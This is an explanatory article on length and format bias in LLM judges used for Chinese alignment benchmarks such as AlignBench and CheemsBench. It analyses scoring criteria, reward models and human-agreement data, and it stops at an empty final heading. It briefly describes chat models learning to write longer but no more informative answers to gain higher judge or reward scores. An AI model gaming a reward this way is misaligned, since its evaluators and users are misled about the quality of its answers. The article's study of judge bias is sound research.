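# Length bias of LLM judges on Chinese alignment benchmarks

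## What is an LLM judge, and when is its preference for long answers a bias?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to grade the answers of other language models. Chinese laboratories use these judges to compare chat models on open-ended requests, such as writing a wedding toast or explaining a line of Tang poetry. The judge reads the request and either scores one answer or picks the better of two.

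LLM judges often give longer answers higher marks. Better content explains part of this preference, because a longer answer can include more facts and reasoning steps. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is the part that better content does not explain. Format bias is the corresponding preference for lists, headings, bold text and other layout. Both biases matter beyond the leaderboard because developers also train models on judges' verdicts, and a model can learn from them to write longer answers that are no more informative.

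### Why models grade open-ended answers

C-Eval and CMMLU, two widely used Chinese benchmarks, consist of exam questions with fixed answers, so a short script can mark them. Essays have no answer key. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, which works badly for essays because two good ones may share almost no phrases. Human graders can mark essays, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, therefore tried GPT-4 as a grader on two sources of English-language comparisons: MT-bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, and votes from the public website Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another.

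In *AlignBench*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023) applied LLM judging to Chinese, noting that hardly anyone had studied how well judges agree with people in that language. Their benchmark has 683 prompts in eight categories, including mathematics, role play and questions on Chinese language and history. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10, using a checked reference answer worth 8 for comparison.

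This is pointwise scoring, in which the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. In pairwise scoring, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. One reason to prefer pointwise scoring is that it needs fewer judgments. Scoring the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested takes 11,611 judgments, while comparing every pair of models on every prompt would take 92,888. A pairwise benchmark can avoid this by comparing each model with a single baseline, as the English benchmark AlpacaEval does. Pairwise judges also suffer from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%.

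Pointwise marks depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* by changing the prompt while keeping the answers the same. Listing the descriptions of the five possible marks from best to worst, instead of worst to best, changed about 24% of GPT-4o's marks on one English benchmark. Adding a reference answer labelled as worth 5 out of 5 changed about 46%. Some of those changes may be improvements, since a reference gives the judge more information. Still, a mark is hard to interpret without knowing which prompt and judge produced it.

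Li and colleagues, who work at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, also observe that industry often prefers pointwise scoring, while most research on judges' biases concerns pairwise comparison. A length effect measured on pairs may not be the same size on AlignBench, because its judge is given one answer and a reference rather than a short and a long answer side by side.

### Judges and reward models in training

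Developers usually train a chat model in three stages. In *YuLan*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe these stages for their own Chinese and English model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on requests paired with good answers. The last stage, human alignment, uses data about which answers people prefer.

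That last stage often involves a reward model, a model trained on preferences to give any answer a number that further training then tries to raise. In the usual recipe the training data are pairs in which someone has marked the better answer, and the reward model adjusts its numbers r until they predict those choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the people or judges who labelled the pairs tended to pick the longer answer, the reward model will learn to give longer answers a higher r, because this helps it predict their choices.

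Reward models and LLM judges overlap in practice. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on human preferences for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For other requests, the reward came from an LLM judge, an ordinary chat model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) prompted to score answers against a reference. Tencent's *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) describes an LLM judge that also supplies rewards but compares two answers at a time, trained on about 200,000 human-labelled comparisons.

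Developers can use preferences in several ways. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the chat model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training moves the chat model in small steps towards higher-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Best-of-n samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that a reward model or judge scores highest, without changing the chat model.

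### Three meanings of "prefers longer answers"

Suppose a user asks 为什么海水是咸的? ("Why is seawater salty?"). One model gives a short answer:

因为河水不断把岩石中的盐分带进海里,水蒸发后盐留了下来。 ("Because rivers keep carrying salt from rocks into the sea, and the salt stays behind when the water evaporates.")

Another model gives the same sentence and then continues:

也就是说,海水之所以咸,是因为盐分随河流入海,而水分蒸发时盐分不会一起离开。 ("In other words, seawater is salty because salt enters the sea with the rivers and does not leave with the water when it evaporates.")

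The long answer has more than twice as many characters as the short one but adds no facts. If a judge gives the short answer 6 and the long answer 8, the 2-point difference is bias, because it comes from the extra length and the user learns the same things from both answers.

Now let Chinese readers mark the same two answers on the same scale. Perhaps they give 6 and 7, because the repetition helps some of them follow the point. The judge's preference for length then exceeds the readers' by 1 point. If the padding annoys them and they give 6 and 5, the excess is 3 points. Writing J for the judge's mark and H for the readers' average, the excess is

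[J(long) − J(short)] − [H(long) − H(short)].

This too is a bias, in the sense that the judge departs from the people whose taste it is meant to predict.

The raw correlation between score and length measures whether scores rise with length across all the answers in a benchmark, whatever the reason, so it does not by itself show bias. The seawater pair would raise it. So would a pair in which the longer answer added that hot springs on the sea floor also release minerals into the water, and there the judge would be right to reward the extra fact. A strong model that happens to write long answers also raises the correlation. Conversely, if the weakest models ramble, a judge that is biased toward length may show no correlation at all.

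*InspectorRAGet* (2024) re-analysed the MT-bench judgements and found that answer length correlates strongly with win rate for the expert annotators as well as for GPT-4. If that correlation alone counted as bias, the experts would be biased too. Some benchmark designers count length towards quality. Liu and colleagues write that good replies to open-ended questions feature "long, detailed, and highly related content".

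A judge can show an equal-content effect without any excess over readers, if readers favor padding as much as it does. Which of the two should worry a developer depends on the benchmark's purpose. The excess matters if the benchmark is supposed to predict which model users will like, because the judge then needs to match users' preferences, including their weakness for padding. If the benchmark is supposed to measure how good the answers are, padding should not affect the judge at all, so the equal-content effect matters. AlignBench partly serves both purposes, since its judge compares answers with a checked reference and its designers validated the judge's scores against human ones.

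The two are also hard to measure for different reasons. To measure the equal-content effect, researchers have to lengthen or shorten answers artificially, which usually changes other qualities too (repetition may make an explanation clearer or more tedious). They can measure the excess over readers on ordinary answers, but people have to rate the same answers as the judge, and the result depends on those raters' habits. A regression can estimate the effect of length from ordinary answers without new human ratings, but it requires assumptions about what else varies with length.

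### The repetitive list test

An early test of length bias in GPT-4 compared answers that differed in length but not in content. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 model answers from MT-bench that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list before the original, so an answer with five items now had ten. A judge failed the test if it preferred the longer answer to the original.

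Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, so they did not pick a winner at random when the answers did not differ.

The gap between the judges is too wide to be luck, but GPT-4's low failure rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Another sample of 23 answers could easily have produced no failures or five. The test also used only one crude kind of padding, obvious repetition, which a careful reader spots at once. A judge can pass it and still favour answers with a wordy introduction or a string of mild caveats. All three judges are now long out of date.

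*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested more recent judges using both padded and truncated answers. When one answer was padded with filler, the two Gemini judges and the Llama judge preferred the longer version, with values from +0.24 to +0.44 on a measure where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was truncated and therefore missing content, all the judges picked the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude and GPT-4o could evidently tell filler from substance on this material. The direction of length bias therefore depends on the judge, so changing a benchmark's judge may change its bias even if the prompts stay the same.

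### Which Chinese benchmarks use judges now

AlignBench spread quickly after its release. Liu and colleagues list ChatGLM, Qwen, DeepSeek, Yi, Baichuan and Abab among the Chinese model families whose developers adopted it. It was still in use in May 2025, when Yang and colleagues evaluated Qwen3 on version 1.1, a revised edition. Their largest model scored 8.94 when it wrote out its reasoning before answering and 8.91 when it did not. Among the other reasoning models in their comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.03, OpenAI's o1 8.86 and DeepSeek-R1 8.76. These scores span only 0.27 points, so even a small preference for length could reorder them. Yang and colleagues do not name the judge in their account of the evaluation, so a reader cannot safely compare these scores with those from another report.

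Researchers who build Chinese training data also kept using AlignBench in 2025. *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (2025) compares fine-tuning datasets by the AlignBench scores of the models trained on them. *COIG-P* (2025), which presents a large set of Chinese preference pairs, uses AlignBench as its main test but replaces the original judge with GPT-4o to save resources. *TaP* (2025), which covers automatic generation of preference data, also uses GPT-4o as the judge.

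There is less evidence for 2026. The delivery company Meituan, which develops the LongCat models, used exams, instruction-following tests and the model-judged ArenaHard-V2 in its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (January 2026) covers mathematics, search, tool use, general reasoning and coding in its evaluation, with no heading for open-ended chat. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) tests a smaller Meituan model in similar areas. One company's reports don't show whether Chinese laboratories in general have stopped using AlignBench, though Meituan's emphasis on agents and checkable answers would leave less room for such a test.

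Model grading is still in use elsewhere. LLMEval publishes a ranking of 59 models on written questions from 13 academic disciplines. Its judge is GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than many of the models it grades.

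## How does AlignBench score an answer, and where can length raise the score?

AlignBench's judge, GPT-4, writes an analysis of each answer, scores the answer on four or five criteria, and then gives it an overall score. The model's total comes from averaging these overall scores by category. A longer answer can score higher at several of these steps, although some of the judge's instructions work against length.

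### One answer, from prompt to mark

Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a riddle from the logical reasoning category: if yesterday were tomorrow, today would be Friday, so what day might it really be? The reference answer is Wednesday. If today were Friday, yesterday would be Thursday, and if that Thursday is actually tomorrow, today is Wednesday. One model replied that the day depends on the context and that the question does not give enough information.

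GPT-4 drafted the reference answers and human annotators corrected them, because the annotators had found the prompts too hard to answer from scratch. For the 66.5% of prompts that depend heavily on knowledge, the annotators also searched the web and recorded the pages and passages that supported the answer. The references differ a lot in length. The one for a question about when the modern Olympics began is just "1896", while the one for a puzzle about the colour of the 600th bead on a string works through the division before giving the colour.

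GPT-4 gets the riddle, the reference and the model's answer in one prompt, along with definitions of the criteria for logical reasoning. It first compares the answer with the reference and explains where the answer falls short. Then it discusses the answer on each criterion and scores it from 1 to 10. GPT-4 gave the riddle answer 1 for factual correctness, 1 for user satisfaction (whether it does what the user wanted), 3 for logical coherence and 1 for completeness, with an overall score of 2.

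No formula produces the overall mark. GPT-4 chooses a whole number, and Liu and colleagues instruct it to be as strict as possible and to let correctness and user satisfaction dominate. The number also has to fit one of five bands:

- 1–2: the answer is irrelevant or harmful, or has an essential factual error.
- 3–4: it has no serious error, but its quality is low and it does not meet the user's needs.
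- 5–6: it broadly meets the user's needs but is weak on some criteria.
- 7–8: it is about as good as the reference and does well on every criterion.
- 9–10: it is clearly better than the reference, meets all the user's needs and comes close to full marks on every criterion.

AlignBench counts the reference answer as an 8. With AlignBench's scoring bands, GPT-4 gave far fewer 9s and 10s than with a general grading prompt adapted from MT-bench, and the spread of its scores was closer to that of human scores.

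### How eight categories become one total

The criteria depend on the category, and so does the weight of a prompt in the total.

| Category | Prompts | Share of total | Criteria besides correctness and user satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 112 | 25% | coherence, completeness |
| Logical reasoning | 92 | 25% | coherence, completeness |
| Professional knowledge | 124 | 8.3% | clarity, completeness |
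| Fundamental language ability | 68 | 8.3% | clarity, completeness |
| Advanced Chinese understanding | 58 | 8.3% | clarity, completeness |
| Writing | 75 | 8.3% | coherence, creativity, richness |
| Task-oriented role play | 116 | 8.3% | coherence, creativity, richness |
| Open-ended questions | 38 | 8.3% | fairness and responsibility, creativity |

Fundamental language ability covers jobs such as classifying a text or extracting information from it, and advanced Chinese understanding covers characters, culture and history. The total is the mean of two halves:

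total = ½ × (mean of mathematics and logical reasoning) + ½ × (mean of the other six categories)

Mathematics and logical reasoning therefore each count for a quarter of the total score, and the six language categories for a twelfth each. Writing, open-ended questions and role play, where the right length is most a matter of taste, together make up a quarter of the score but about a third of the prompts (229 of 683). Because the language categories have equal weight but different numbers of prompts, one open-ended question counts about three times as much as one role-play prompt.

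If a model starts writing longer answers and gains one point on every prompt in those three categories, with no change elsewhere, its total rises by 0.25. If it gains one point on every prompt in the language half, its total rises by 0.5. The reasoning half reduces the effect of length only if GPT-4 does not also give higher scores to long solutions to mathematics problems.

Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4's scores to help choose the benchmark's prompts. They had three models answer the candidate prompts, scored the answers with GPT-4, and discarded the half of the prompts with the highest average scores as too easy. If GPT-4 overrated long answers at that stage, they may have discarded some prompts that invite long answers because those prompts looked easier than they were. Nobody has checked this, and the effect could well be small.

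### Where a longer answer can gain

Richness (丰富度) is the criterion on which length can most easily raise the score. It is defined as plenty of information, depth, context, variety, detailed explanations and examples. An answer can nearly always include more of these, and the definition sets no upper limit. Richness applies to writing and role play, a sixth of the total. It also applies to translation prompts, which formally belong to fundamental language ability but which Liu and colleagues grade like writing because some of them call for creativity. Richness is an odd criterion for translation because a good translation usually doesn't add examples.

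Completeness (完备性) is scored in five categories, which make up three quarters of the benchmark. It measures whether the answer gives enough information and leaves out nothing important. This should favour length less than richness does, because adding to an answer that is already complete shouldn't raise its score. But the judge decides what is important, and a long answer is less likely to have left some of it out.

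A judge can also reward detail in answers to the open-ended questions. These questions have neither criterion, but user satisfaction, one of the two dominant criteria in every category, includes whether the response is comprehensive (全面). Liu and colleagues consider good open-ended answers to be long and detailed, which suggests that they would not object. They also had models answer the open-ended, writing and role-play prompts at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, to encourage longer and more varied answers. They used a low temperature for the more factual categories.

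If GPT-4 simply averaged the five criteria for a piece of writing, two extra points for richness would raise the average by 0.4. Because the overall mark is a whole number, many answers would keep the same mark and some would gain a full point, but the mean score across the 75 writing prompts would still rise. Correctness and user satisfaction dominate the overall mark, so the direct effect of richness should be smaller than in a plain average.

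It might also be larger, if a high mark on one criterion raises the marks on others. GPT-4 marks all the criteria in one response, so the marks may not be independent. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that when a prompt asks for marks on several criteria, changing the order of the criteria changes the marks. They did not test whether extra detail raises a mark for, say, creativity, but their result makes it risky to assume that any reward for length is limited to richness and completeness.

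A higher richness score does not always come with a higher correctness score. In AlignBench's criterion averages, one ChatGLM model scores higher than the older of two GPT-4 versions on richness (7.79 against 7.41) but lower on correctness (6.85 against 8.00). The comparison is rough because the correctness average covers all the categories and the richness average covers only a few. The ChatGLM answers may also be richer in a way that readers value.

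Comparison with the reference answer can also raise the score of a longer answer. To earn a 9 or 10, an answer has to be clearly better than the reference, and the easiest way to look better is to include everything in the reference and add something. An answer could also improve on the reference by explaining the same thing in half the words, but GPT-4's first task is to look for shortcomings compared with the reference, and it is easier to point to a missing fact than to a needless sentence.

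How much an answer can improve on the reference depends on how detailed the reference is. An answer can add little to a worked solution but a great deal to a reference that only gives "1896". A very detailed reference may also make a short, correct answer look incomplete. GPT-4 drafted the references, so many of them probably reflect its typical length and layout.

The sensitivity to a reference that Li and colleagues found in GPT-4o also appeared in DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, two Chinese models that a laboratory might well use as judges. Adding a reference answer scored 5 out of 5 changed between 38% and 45% of these two judges' scores on two English benchmarks. No answer could score higher than that reference, whereas AlignBench gives its reference 8 out of 10, which leaves room for an answer to score higher. The test therefore shows that judges respond to references, but not whether a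 reference scored at 8 leads them to favour longer answers.

### What works against length

Clarity (清晰度) is the only criterion whose definition mentions concision. It measures whether the answer uses concise language and structure so that the user can understand it easily. It applies to fundamental language ability, advanced Chinese understanding and professional knowledge, which make up a quarter of the total. It does not apply to writing, role play or open-ended questions, where padding is hardest to detect by other means. In those categories a judge could still mark a rambling answer down for user satisfaction or coherence, but the definitions don't require it.

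The priority given to correctness is probably a stronger check on length bias. An essential factual error should cap the overall mark at 2, however long and well organised the answer is. In mathematics and logic problems, the judge can usually find such an error by checking the reference answer. A wedding toast or a piece of advice has fewer facts to get wrong, so correctness will seldom separate a padded answer from a concise one.

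Length can raise or lower the score for user satisfaction. A paragraph fails a request for a ten-character slogan, but when a user asks for travel advice without giving a length, the judge decides how long an answer can be and still count as "comprehensive and appropriate".

### A long wrong answer about an integral

Liu and colleagues state that scoring an answer on several criteria reduces verbosity bias. Their one example is a prompt that asks for the integral of xⁿ from 0 to 1, where n is a positive integer. The reference answer reaches the correct result, 1/(n+1), in a few lines.

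The model's answer is much longer. It calculates the integral for n = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, getting the first one wrong (1 instead of 1/2). It then extrapolates a general formula that simplifies to 1/n and gives a faulty proof by induction. The formula gives 1/2 for n = 2, which contradicts the answer's own correct result of 1/3.

With the general prompt, GPT-4 gave this answer 7. It identified the error in the final formula but described it as small, and it wrote that working through the cases was helpful for learning about integrals. With AlignBench's own prompt, GPT-4 gave the answer 3 overall, with 2 for correctness, 2 for user satisfaction, 6 for coherence and 2 for completeness.

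That is a large improvement, but 3 is still a little generous. A wrong general formula is surely an essential error when the question asks only for the formula, so the bands would cap the score at 2. The mark equals the plain average of the four criteria, which suggests that the 6 for coherence raised it despite the instruction to give correctness and user satisfaction the most weight.

The example is weaker evidence about length than it looks, because Liu and colleagues do not report marks for a short version of the same wrong answer. If GPT-4 with the general prompt would also have given 7 to a bare "1/n", the high mark came from leniency about errors. GPT-4's analysis makes this unlikely, because GPT-4 gave credit for the working there, but the size of the length effect is unknown. A fair test would be to mark the long and short versions with both prompts and see whether the gap between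 their marks shrinks.

AlignBench's prompt also differs from the general one in both its scoring bands and its separate criteria. A third prompt in the study has the bands without the separate criteria, but the example doesn't include a mark from it, so the drop from 7 to 3 might come mainly from the bands' rule that essential errors earn 1 or 2.

Mathematics is also a favourable category for the claim because AlignBench's mathematics criteria omit "level of detail", which the general prompt lists among the things to consider. The criteria for writing and role play include richness, which makes detail a consideration again.

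### A false detail about the Olympics

In another case from the same paper, extra material raised the mark. The question is what year the modern Olympic Games began, and the reference answer is "1896". The model's answer gives the year and adds that the first Games took place in Athens and that more than thirty countries took part. According to Liu and colleagues, the real number was 13.

GPT-4 scored the answer 9. It wrote that the reference gave only the date, while the added background helped the reader understand how the modern Olympics began. It also described the answer as close to the reference in quality, which would mean a 7 or 8 in AlignBench's scoring bands.

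A bare "1896" matches the reference exactly and should get 8. If the judge followed that rule, the longer answer gained a point from its extra sentences, one of which misinforms the user about the number of countries. The mention of Athens is correct and mildly useful, so a reader might also have preferred the longer answer, though one who knew the number of countries would probably have marked it down.

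GPT-4 missed the error because the reference didn't include the number of countries. Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 marked down a model for correctly answering India when asked which country bordering China has the highest GDP. The reference answer was Japan, which is wrong, and GPT-4 itself answered India when they asked it directly. These cases suggest that the judge checks claims against the reference when the reference covers them, and may accept other claims without checking them. Longer answers usually make more claims that the reference doesn't cover. The risk of missed errors is greatest for factual questions with very short references, and Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate fact-checking tool.

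These two chosen cases do not show how often either outcome happens. The best evidence for that is a larger comparison between the judge and people.

### How well the judge agrees with people

Liu and colleagues drew 400 prompts from AlignBench, giving the small categories extra weight so that each had enough prompts. They collected 3,200 answers from eight models, ranging from a 7-billion-parameter Chinese version of Llama 2 to GPT-4. Human annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 while looking at the reference. GPT-4 then scored the answers using the general prompt, the prompt with bands, and the full AlignBench prompt with bands and criteria.

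The main measure is sample-level correlation, which correlates the judge's marks with human ratings across the models' answers to each prompt, then averages the results over all prompts. A value of 1 means that the marks and ratings fall on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

| | General prompt | With bands | With bands and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.638 |
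| Professional knowledge | 0.738 | 0.709 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | 0.669 | 0.689 | 0.677 |
| Role play | 0.621 | 0.673 | 0.653 |
| Writing | 0.548 | 0.524 | 0.544 |
| Open-ended questions | 0.524 | 0.541 | 0.539 |

The full prompt does best overall, but it beats the general prompt by only 0.02, and Liu and colleagues give no margin of error. Agreement is lowest for writing and open-ended questions, and on writing the full prompt does no better than the general one. Results are similar on a second measure. When people rated one answer above another, GPT-4 ordered the pair the same way in 75.3% of cases with the full prompt and 75.1% with the general prompt. For writing, the full prompt did worse, at 69.7% against 71.4%.

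The category-specific criteria brought little or no gain in the categories where length is hardest to judge. Length may not have caused the disagreement, though. People also disagree more about poems than about arithmetic, and Liu and colleagues do not report how often their annotators agreed with one another.

Human ratings can be noisy even when the raters are trained. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had three trained people rate each of 5,364 answers on six criteria. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement averaged 0.28, and was 0.47 for both helpfulness and completeness. These figures are low partly because most answers got high marks, which raises the agreement expected by chance. All three raters gave the same mark 81% of the time. Still, no judge could correlate perfectly with ratings like these.

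Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare the analyses GPT-4 wrote with each of the three prompts. Excluding ties, people preferred the full prompt's analysis to the general prompt's in 58.3% of comparisons. Length may have influenced these preferences, because the guidelines told annotators that a good analysis is comprehensive and detailed. The full prompt makes GPT-4 discuss every criterion, so its analyses will tend to be longer.

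### Why high agreement can hide a length bias

Liu and colleagues list verbosity among the possible biases of LLM judges in their limitations section. They say such biases could make the evaluation of certain models less accurate, and they leave the problem to future research. This position is more cautious than their claim about the integral, and it fits the numbers better, since a judge can agree closely with people and still add marks for length.

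A judge can give long answers an extra point and still correlate closely with human scores. Suppose people score four answers 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the judge gives the same scores except for one extra point for each long answer. If the first and third answers are long, the judge's scores are 4, 5, 7 and 8, and their correlation with the human scores is 0.96. If the two best answers are long, the judge's scores are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the correlation is 0.99.

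The bonus is even easier to miss when comparing whole models. The study's system-level correlation compares each model's average mark from the judge with its average from people. It was 0.998 for both the general and full prompts, and 0.999 with bands. These figures are high partly because of the choice of models, since almost any judge can tell GPT-4 from a weak 7-billion-parameter model. The judge gave the wrong integral a 7 under the general prompt, yet that prompt has the same correlation as the full one.

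*AudioJudge* (2025) measured the same thing in speech evaluation. It tested models that grade spoken answers, using pairs that people had rated as ties, and all the judges significantly preferred the longer answer. Their correlation with human results still stayed above 0.9, because the bias mainly affected close pairs, which made up about 20% of the data, and did not favour particular models. On AlignBench, the bias may favour particular models, because one developer may train its model to write longer answers while another does not. Bias in close comparisons also matters there because a leaderboard is supposed to settle them.

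The annotators may also have favored padded answers, as GPT-4 did. If so, even perfect agreement between them and GPT-4 would not rule out that length raises scores when content is equal. Showing them the reference may have reduced this bias by drawing their attention to the facts, or it may have led them to reward answers for adding material that wasn't in the reference, as GPT-4 did.

Liu and colleagues' 3,200 rated answers could support a more direct test. To find out whether judges favour their own answers, Spiliopoulou and colleagues used a regression that predicts the judge's mark from the human mark plus a bonus for the judge's own work. The same approach could estimate a bonus for length:

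judge's mark = a + b × human mark + c × length + error

Here a and b allow for the judge being stricter than people or using a different scale, and c is the extra credit the judge gives for length among answers that people rated equally. Estimating c separately for each category would show whether richness matters in writing and role play, and running the regression for all three prompts would show whether AlignBench's criteria reduce this extra credit. *Judging the Judges* found that the direction of the bias can differ between judges, so a value of c for the original GPT-4 would not carry over to GPT-4o.

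Even this estimate could overstate the judge's bias. Human ratings measure quality imperfectly, and longer answers are often better, so c could include some of the quality that the ratings miss.

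## Do judges prefer long and formatted Chinese answers more than people do?

GPT-4o probably prefers long Chinese answers more than people do. In a large Chinese dataset from 2025, the answers that GPT-4o chose were on average 16% longer than the ones it rejected. The answers that people chose were 2% longer in one part of the same project and 2% to 4% shorter in another. This comparison is imperfect because people and GPT-4o labelled different prompts, and the answers differed in content as well as length. The evidence on formatting is weaker for Chinese, since the clearest controlled test is in English and only two people judged its pairs.

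### The annotators and the prompt behind the Cheems data

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, collected Chinese preferences to train and test reward models. Their test set, CheemsBench, has 2,492 prompts, 1,146 from public datasets (including AlignBench) and 1,346 from real users. In their training set, CheemsPreference, people labelled the answers to 3,260 prompts and GPT-4o labelled the answers to 27,861. Each prompt has about five answers from models such as Qwen2, Llama 3.1, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

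The 29 annotators were full-time professionals with bachelor's degrees. They compared three answers at a time and could look up facts. Each made about 40 comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, which is surely longer than most users spend on a chatbot's reply. Two annotators labelled each prompt independently and had to settle disagreements by the written guidelines rather than personal judgment. Under those guidelines, a helpful answer avoids redundant information, so the annotators may have liked length less than ordinary users do.

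GPT-4o also had a rule about length in its Chinese prompt, 避免任何长度偏见 ("avoid any length bias"). It was shown two answers in random order and replied with only A, B or C (no clear difference), without writing an analysis first. The prompt also listed a few criteria for each kind of request. Richness is not among them, though AlignBench includes it for writing and role play, and one criterion for knowledge questions is concise language. A preference for length that persists under this prompt would probably persist under AlignBench's too.

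### How much longer are the chosen answers?

Wen and colleagues report the average length of chosen and rejected answers in Chinese characters.

| Who labelled the pairs | Pairs | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, training set | 332,370 | 457.9 | 394.2 | +63.7 (+16%) |
| People, training set | 37,618 | 440.2 | 432.8 | +7.3 (+2%) |
| People, benchmark, public prompts | 7,838 | 437.5 | 454.0 | −16.5 (−4%) |
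| People, benchmark, user requests | 9,762 | 437.0 | 446.4 | −9.5 (−2%) |

The fairest comparison is between the two parts of the training set, one judged by GPT-4o and the other by people, because both draw on the same kinds of prompts and the same pool of models. Chosen and rejected answers together average about 426 characters in GPT-4o's part and 437 in people's. But the gap in average length between chosen and rejected answers is almost nine times as large in GPT-4o's part.

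Better content does not easily explain GPT-4o's preference for the longer answers, because the annotators should then have chosen them too. GPT-4o's choices might reflect merits that the annotators missed, but the annotators had 12 minutes per comparison and tools for checking facts, so they were in a good position to notice them.

The negative gaps in the benchmark do not mean that people dislike length. Its answers came from a somewhat different set of models, without GPT-4o or the Qwen2.5 family. Wen and colleagues also used automatic rules to remove abnormally long answers from the training set, but relied on annotators to discard garbled ones from the benchmark. A few long, rambling answers that people rightly rejected could have raised the rejected group's average length.

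Wen and colleagues used a reward model trained on the human labels to resolve contradictions among GPT-4o's verdicts, then balanced the data so that the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. They do not say whether they measured the average lengths for GPT-4o before or after this filtering, but the number of pairs suggests that it was before. If every prompt had exactly the average of 5.29 answers, there would be about 316,000 possible pairs, and somewhat more because the number of answers varies. The total is 332,370, so filtering is unlikely to have removed many. If the averages do come from the balanced data, GPT-4o's original preference for length was probably even stronger.

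### Why averages can hide a preference

The average length gap between chosen and rejected answers can be near zero even when people usually pick the longer answer. Suppose someone judges ten pairs. In nine of them, one answer is 100 characters longer than the other, and the person picks the longer one. In the tenth, one answer is 900 characters longer, and the person picks the shorter one. The chosen and rejected answers then have the same average length.

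Something like this seems to have happened with the Cheems annotators. Wen and colleagues plotted how often people and GPT-4o chose an answer by how much longer it was than the alternative. Both tended to choose the longer answer when the difference was moderate, but people tended to choose the shorter one when the difference was very large. Wen and colleagues call the preferences "not very pronounced" overall.

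That description is compatible with GPT-4o's gap of 64 characters. When one answer is 600 characters longer, the pair adds 600 to the total gap if the longer answer wins and subtracts 600 if it loses. If GPT-4o picks the longer answer in 55% of such pairs, their average gap is +60 characters. If people pick it in 45%, the average is −60. A difference of only ten percentage points in how often the longer answer wins would change the average gap by 120 characters.

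Judges may therefore favor long answers more than readers do mainly when the two answers differ greatly in length. If so, AlignBench scores would be most misleading for a model that writes far longer answers than the models it is compared with, and less so for one that adds a sentence or two.

Wen and colleagues have the data for a better comparison. For another experiment, they had GPT-4o label the benchmark's answers, which people had already ranked. GPT-4o agreed with people on roughly two-thirds of these pairs, and length might explain some of the disagreement on the rest. GPT-4o was also less consistent than people. 26% of its verdicts on the public prompts and 32% on the user requests conflicted with the final ranking built from them, against 20% and 22% for people. Counting how often GPT-4o and people each chose the longer answer in the same pairs would remove the problem of different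 prompts. The published averages for the benchmark cover only the human labels.

When Wen and colleagues balanced GPT-4o's labels by length, a reward model trained on them agreed with the annotators more often. This is another hint that people do not fully share GPT-4o's preference for longer answers.

### Creative writing of equal length

*Beyond Correctness* presents another dataset with Chinese text, WritingPreferenceBench, which pairs creative texts of similar length and factual accuracy. It has 1,800 pairs with human preferences, 600 in Chinese and 1,200 in English. Prompted judges chose the text that people preferred in 53.9% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Ordinary reward models agreed with people in 52.7% of pairs, and reward models that wrote out their reasoning in 81.8%.

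GPT-4 ordered about 70% of pairs as people did on AlignBench's writing prompts, much better than 53.9%. The difference isn't necessarily due to length, because AlignBench's pairs also include mistakes by weak models, which a judge can spot without any taste in prose. The 53.9% score suggests that much of the disagreement about writing would remain after correcting for length. That score pools the two languages, so the figure for Chinese alone could be higher or lower.

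### Length in spoken English answers

Few studies measure the length preferences of people and judges in the same way. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, did so for spoken conversations in English, with length measured in seconds of audio. People chose the longer of two answers in 56.5% of comparisons and the shorter in 43.5%, a difference of 12.9 points before rounding. For the three judges, the difference varied a lot:

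- Qwen-Omni-Turbo: 17.3 points
- GPT-4o Realtime: 14.2 points
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 4.1 points

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only judge that clearly differs from people, and it chose the longer answer less often than they did. Du and colleagues conclude that LLM judges overvalue length more than people do, but their evidence is the result for Qwen-Omni-Turbo alone (17.3, against 12.9 for people), and that gap could be chance. The longer answer won 53.6% to 59.3% of the time with people and 56.7% to 60.6% with Qwen-Omni-Turbo (95% intervals).

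A single model's length preference can change with the task. In *Judging the Judges*, Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred written answers padded with filler. The two answers in each pair had the same content, so length could determine the verdict. Du and colleagues' answers came from different speech models and differed in many other ways, so length would matter less. Most pairs of answers from real chat models are more like theirs.

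### Padding in controlled tests

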